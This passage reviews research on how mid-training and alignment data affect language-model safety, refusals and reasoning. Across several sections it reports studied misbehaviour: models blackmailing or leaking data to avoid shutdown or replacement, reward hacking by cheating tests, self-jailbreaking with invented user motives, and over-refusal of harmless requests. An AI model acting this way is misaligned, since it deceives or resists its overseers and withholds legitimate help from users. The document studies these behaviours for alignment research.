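Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *STAR-1*. They trained five models on the same 1,000 safety examples. DeepSeek had already trained all five to imitate R1's reasoning, starting from Qwen2.5-Math for the two smallest and from general models for the others. The safety score below is the percentage of safe answers, and the reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

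| Model | Built from | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | mathematics model | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | mathematics model | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | general model | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started about 10 points behind the Llama model in safety and finished about one point behind. It lost 3.0 points in reasoning, while Llama lost 1.1. This is only weak evidence that specialisation increases the loss of capability, because the models also differ in family and size. The difference between the two losses is also small, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.0 points.

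The comparison is slight evidence against the claim about the number of examples, since 1,000 were enough for both kinds of model. It can't show whether 200 would have been enough for the general model. Testing that would require training each model on increasing numbers of examples and recording when it first reached, say, 90% safe answers.

The reasons to expect specialised models to respond differently to safety and preference training come from tasks with checkable answers, not from work on refusals. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 rollouts fail. Small models that kept training on some mid-training text during RL also learned a second task slightly better.

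### What a worse starting point would cost

Mid-training might affect alignment simply by changing how often the model behaves safely before alignment begins. The following calculation illustrates this with invented starting points. RLHF usually maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here π is the trained model, $\pi_0$ the original, β the penalty coefficient, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose every safe answer earns Δ more reward than every unsafe one. If the original model answers safely with probability p, the trained model does so with probability q, where

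$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

The divergence on that prompt is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. To reach 95% safe answers, the model needs the following:

| Safe answers at the start | Reward gap needed | Divergence | Safe answers if the gap is only 2.9β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9β | 6.36 nats | 2% |
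| 5% | 5.9β | 2.65 nats | 50% |
| 20% | 4.3β | 1.34 nats | 83% |
| 50% | 2.9β | 0.49 nats | 95% |

If mid-training lowered the rate of safe responses before preference training from 50% to 5%, a reward that would have raised the rate to 95% would raise it only to 50%. A developer could make up the difference by doubling the reward gap between safe and unsafe responses or by halving β, the KL penalty coefficient. Halving β also lets the model move further from its starting point on every other kind of prompt, which could reduce its capability. Mid-training can also raise the starting rate, for example if its instruction data includes refusals.

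The calculation describes the best solution but not how many examples or steps training needs to find it. It does not show whether other abilities will suffer, since a large divergence on harmful prompts need not affect mathematics at all, or whether the new behaviour will last. It also assumes that the reward consistently favours safe answers. In the medical and financial experiment, the financial model gave more safe answers to the attack prompts than the medical model before DPO, but fewer after the same training.

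Preference training can still fail when a model very rarely shows the desired behaviour at the start, even if the training metrics look nearly perfect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the refusal above the harmful answer in almost every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

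This can happen because DPO measures how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. If a refusal starts out a million times less likely than a harmful answer and ends up a thousand times less likely, the pair is a success by DPO's measure, but the model will still almost never refuse. The paper attributes the failure to the model's strong initial tendency to comply and the small amount of data. The model was not specialised in any subject, so the result supports the argument about starting points but does not show that specialisation creates bad ones.

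### Olmo 3's safety scores by stage

Olmo 3 has the most complete public record of a model's safety after mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores, where higher is safer:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Safety prompts made up about 5% of the Instruct models' SFT data (roughly 110,000 prompts) and 10% of their DPO data (roughly 27,000). Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 3.2 points on safety during DPO. The RL stage used mathematics, code and general chat, with no separate safety set. During that stage, safety rose slightly in the larger model and fell in the smaller one.

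These scores can't show what mid-training did, because every stage in a row builds on the same mid-trained base model. Isolating its effect would require applying the same post-training to a second base model with a different mid-training mix or no mid-training. The table also has no scores from before SFT. The first column for the Instruct models reflects two stages of SFT, because their SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.

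Post-training alone can produce large differences. The two 7-billion-parameter models share a base model but finished 17 points apart. Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with the previous generation doesn't help, because the data changed at every stage and the results differ by model size. OLMo 2 scored higher than its successor at 7 billion parameters (91.1) but lower at 32 billion (84.2).

### The capability cost of safety training

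*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on a reasoning model as the drop in its reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much reasoning ability a model lost when it was trained to refuse. The model was s1.1-32B, a Qwen assistant that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces.

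Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a fixed, short piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about each request. The reasoning score averages AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH500, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 test prompts that received harmful answers.

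| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen assistant | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model almost completely safe but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, to below that of the assistant it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points but left the model almost twice as harmful as the original assistant. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so compute was not the problem.

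Much of the loss from DirectRefusal may have come from its format. The model saw the same short reasoning 1,000 times and may have learned to stop thinking early on every kind of question. That would explain why training on data about harmful requests made it so much worse at mathematics. Comparing the lengths of its answers to mathematics problems before and after this training would help to settle the question.

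Training on SafeChain had mixed results for two other models built from the same Qwen assistant. It lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only one point, perhaps because a closely related DeepSeek model had written its examples, but the rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO's score by 8 points and made the model no safer.

This is direct evidence that safety training can reduce reasoning ability, but it doesn't show that the earlier reasoning training made that loss larger. To show that, Huang and colleagues would have had to train the original Qwen assistant on the same refusals and measure how much reasoning ability it lost. The reasoning training was also fine-tuning on reasoning traces rather than mid-training.

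In the later *STAR-1* study, five models lost much less of their reasoning ability, 1.1% on average, also after five passes over 1,000 examples. In those examples, R1 reasons through a written safety policy before answering. Wang, Tu and colleagues kept only examples that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, relevance and reasoning, and they used a learning rate one-fifth of the earlier study's. The two studies used different tests, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the safety tax depends heavily on the training recipe.

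*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) changed only which weights were trained. Training on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept reasoning close to its original level. A rank-one update, the smallest LoRA allows, was enough for the best balance between safety and reasoning. If such a small change can teach refusal, a large loss of reasoning is probably avoidable. Short reasoning traces may not be harmful in themselves, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter traces gave a better balance.

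Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which mathematics tests may not detect. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied the same safety DPO to several assistants and tested them on safe questions that sound dangerous. With nearly 4,000 training samples, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct refused more than 20% of these questions, while Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's refusal rate stayed stable. The two models are similar in size, but their whole training histories differ, so mid-training is only one of many possible reasons for the gap.

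The effect of safety data on capability also depends on the rest of the fine-tuning data. Ettinger and colleagues added as many as 100,000 safety examples to each of two mixes for fine-tuning OLMo 2, one of reasoning traces and one of ordinary instructions. The average score on other tasks rose from 39.2 to 40.9 with the reasoning mix but fell from 29.0 to 27.0 with the instruction mix. With the instruction mix, the score on a programming test also fell from 23.2 to 14.0.

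### How long safety lasts

Further training on harmless subjects can make a safe model comply with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared assistants with versions trained further on mathematics, code or similar reasoning. The original assistants complied with fewer than 5% of a set of harmful requests, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%. The increase occurred after SFT, after RL and after both, and in one case 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to cause it.

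The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In many cases, a model noted in its reasoning that a request was harmful, then supplied an innocent motive that the user had never mentioned and complied.

Prevention took little data here too. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model from the original assistant. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. However, it still invented excuses in about 37% of its safe responses before refusing.

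These assistants learned to refuse before they were specialised, whereas a base model normally goes through mid-training before it learns to refuse. The result is therefore a clear warning for anyone who continues training a finished assistant on a specialised subject, but it doesn't show that safety training added after mid-training would be fragile.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that all alignment is fragile because it uses so little data. They treat a model as a compressor of everything it has trained on. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set that the model trains on later. As $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to each of the other two sets changes, with rates related by

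$$\text{rate for } D_2 \;\approx\; k \times \text{rate for } D_1, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},$$

up to a constant factor. With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion of alignment, k is 6,000, so a little later training disturbs alignment thousands of times faster than it disturbs general language ability.

The theorem gives little reason to worry about mid-training in particular. Adding 100 billion tokens of mid-training to $D_1$ would raise k from 6,000 to 6,100, an increase of less than 2%. The theory also treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, so it doesn't account for whether the specialised text came early or late. Ji and colleagues list the theory's assumption about how probability is distributed within each data set as its main limitation.

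One of the two effects the experiments tested for was resistance, which means that a model is easier to train back towards its original behaviour than forward into alignment. To test for it, the researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Training loss was lower when later checkpoints imitated earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, although several gaps on safety data were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also used different text, so the loss may have been lower because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

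Rebound means that a model reverts faster the more alignment training it has had. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe examples started out safest but lost that safety fastest. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, but they did so at every checkpoint, however long the first stage had lasted. Both studies suggest that a little contrary training can undo alignment, but they disagree about whether more alignment training makes the reversal faster.

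Ji and colleagues also found that later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, rebounded faster. This resembles the fragility of overtrained OLMo checkpoints, and learning-rate decay late in pretraining might contribute here as well. None of these experiments used models specialised in a subject.

The claim that mid-training makes safety less robust depends on an inference. Mid-training usually ends with learning-rate decay, which can leave a model more sensitive to later changes in its weights. That sensitivity could make refusals easier to erase, but it could also make them easier to teach. The experiments on sensitivity measured forgetting of general text and skills, so they don't show which effect would be larger for safety.

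Developers might avoid the problem by including safety examples in mid-training, but the evidence on whether the benefit lasts is mixed. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the benefit survived later fine-tuning that used only general data, but in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), small amounts of conflicting data could override it.

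## Alignment data placed in mid-training

A developer can include some alignment data in mid-training as ordinary text instead of leaving all of it to post-training. Researchers have tried stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, explanations of a model's intended principles, and web pages rewritten or annotated for safety. If this text gives post-training a better starting point, the model might need fewer safety examples later.

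### Documents about AI systems behaving well

The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model might learn from them how an AI assistant is supposed to act. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. One trained on ordinary data, and another on data that a keyword filter had stripped of most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems making good choices in one model's data and bad choices in the other's.

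The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as a way to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety articles and a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations from the articles, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect spread further. These are the rates at which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

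| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good AI behavior worked much better than removing examples of bad behavior. Many of the added documents show an AI considering the misaligned option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such choices.

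All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 for safety. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, while the model trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one, so post-training did not fully preserve the models' earlier ranking.

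This comparison favours the documents because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents and the test both concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They did not train the ordinary model on conversations about deception and power-seeking, so we can't tell from the study whether the documents would reduce the number of safety examples needed later.

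The documents also came with some loss of capability. These scores are from after post-training, and the average covers seven tests:

| When the aligned documents entered | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 |
| Throughout training | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 |
| Mid-training only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 |
| The last 1% of training only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 |

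MMLU scores fell by 6 points in both late versions, though Tice and colleagues describe them as largely consistent and call the loss in performance minimal. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A more serious objection is that the test resembles the inserted text. Each article question had, on average, about 2,800 documents describing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. When the team posted an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suspected that this similarity explained much of the effect, because more general stories about good AI had worked less well. The team replied that those stories were closer to novels and contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave. That could explain the weaker results, but it doesn't rule out the reader's explanation.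 The textbook questions partly answer the objection because no documents targeted them, but they have the same two-choice format and cover similar risks.

### Late insertion and insertion throughout pretraining

The version trained on aligned documents throughout used 5.5 billion tokens of them, and the two versions that added them only late in training used 500 million each. After post-training, the first version chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the version that added the documents only in the last 1% of training. About a tenth of the text produced nearly the same result. This is convenient for developers, who can add such documents to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

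Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using a more closely matched comparison. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant, and had a Qwen model add short first-person reflections based on it to about 10% of their web documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the reflections spread throughout 500 billion tokens of training, and another with the same reflections only in mid-training. Both models trained on the same tokens in total and then had the same SFT.

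Late insertion worked as well as early insertion, or better, for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But it did not help on dilemmas that offered a risky choice, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial, where the model with early insertion did 19 points better. This gap was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on less data. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but small experiments could miss a benefit of early insertion.

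Adding more safety examples in post-training did not reproduce the effect of early insertion on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the 300,000 SFT conversations from zero to 60%, or 180,000 examples. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first few per cent and little after 5%, while behaviour in the dilemmas barely changed. But early insertion gave an advantage in the dilemmas only when they rewrote the SFT answers in the style of the reflections, which adds to the work the method requires.

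The two studies may disagree because they inserted different text. Tice and colleagues used documents that describe how an AI acts in situations like those in the test, and a model can learn that behavior quickly. A comment on a web page gives much less information about what an AI should do in a drug trial, so a model may need to see such comments in many contexts before they affect its choices.

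Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that starting earliest is not always best. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added harmful web pages rewritten with context about the dangers, conversations containing refusals, and in some runs a tag marking unsafe text. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

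With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that first received safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe text. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at 20% worked best. Starting at 0% was best when the developers used the tag during generation to discard continuations that the model predicted would be unsafe. Average capability scores were slightly higher with earlier starts, at 37.2% for 0% and 35.6% for 60%. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, so these experiments did not test adding safety text only in mid-training.

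### Explaining the intended principles

Documents can also explain why a model should behave in a certain way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec.

In a small experiment, the documents determined how a model generalised from its fine-tuning data. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability. Another was trained on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations that expressed these preferences and fitted either explanation. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in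 art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The main experiment used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The test put the model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges with no tools, so the test looked very different from the training. These are the rates of harmful action:

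| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone had much less effect than the combination. The test resembles the inserted text less than Tice and colleagues' test did, but the topics still overlap because Li and colleagues designed this spec to discourage self-preservation and explained why fear of termination can distort a model's judgement.

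Li and colleagues also measured how much the documents reduced the need for later alignment data. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data with the documents than without them to reach a similar rate of harmful action. For Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about 60-fold when the conversations contained no written-out reasoning and 10-fold when they did.

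This is the most direct evidence that mid-training can let a developer align a model with far fewer examples of good behaviour, but the figures don't count the mid-training documents. If a conversation averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations would come to 40 million tokens, about as much as the documents, so the total amount of training might be no smaller. At the largest data sizes, Qwen3-32B with written-out reasoning took close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. Each point comes from a single training run, and no RL followed.

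The content of the spec also mattered. Some models trained on rules alone reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, cut it to 12%.

Anthropic used a similar method in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), which trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that act in line with it. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on these tests. It also changed its SFT and RL data,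 so that score can't be attributed to the documents alone.

### What survives later training

Most of these studies stopped after SFT or DPO, whereas frontier developers then run long periods of RL on mathematics, code and agent tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) included RL in its tests, using a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

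On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On five of the seven chat tests, the models trained on documents about aligned AI and misaligned AI had similar results. On one of the other two, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better. The three models' average results on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

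Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well in chat as models trained on neither, so OpenAI suggests that exposure to text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. It also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that other kinds of document or earlier insertion might work better. The documents may never have affected behaviour on agent tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that RL erased their effect there. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, has since accepted that "alignment pretraining is not a one-size-fits-all solution" under production post-training. It now aims to find starting points that stay aligned through RL.

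Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through RL on all their measures. However, their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the behaviour the documents encouraged. The two laboratories' results may differ because the benefit lasts only when later training reinforces it, but their documents, models and tests also differed. Training models on Anthropic's documents and then applying RL only on mathematics and code would help to separate these explanations.

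Even ordinary SFT can remove the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a copy trained on a similar number of questions and answers. After both were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, respectively. The documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the initial lead is weak evidence that the document format helped.

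By contrast, the earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* found that further SFT on multiple-choice and Python questions made the model with aligned documents slightly more aligned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because of training order, since they added documents to a finished assistant instead of a base model.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early insertion gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. The reflections therefore did not remove the need for later safety data, though models with early insertion still did better on the dilemmas.

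### Knowing the principles and acting on them

A model might learn to describe good behaviour without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* showed a clearer gap between a model's knowledge and its actions. Its models chose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples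 with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recalled and endorsed the charter as well as before.

The 164 examples were only 2% of the set, but they were the only ones that showed which motive to follow. The result is therefore better evidence that direct examples outweigh documents than that a little random noise would cancel the documents' effect. Replacing SFT with RL also weakened that effect, even with no conflicting examples. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after RL without written-out reasoning. When the model did reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

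In the same study, the documents only partly replaced later fine-tuning examples. Those examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised GLM's compliance from 19% to 53%, still well below its performance on the demonstrated rules. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing a model following them.

With some kinds of RL, the documents can even increase misaligned behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating, such as by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then defended this view under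 questioning and in debate. After RL on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during RL prevented most of the harm.

In another run, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did lead the model to adopt those views after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one. Their model was a finished assistant, so a base model might respond differently. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their own documents would prevent reward hacking, and they say developers still need to reward the right behaviour during RL.
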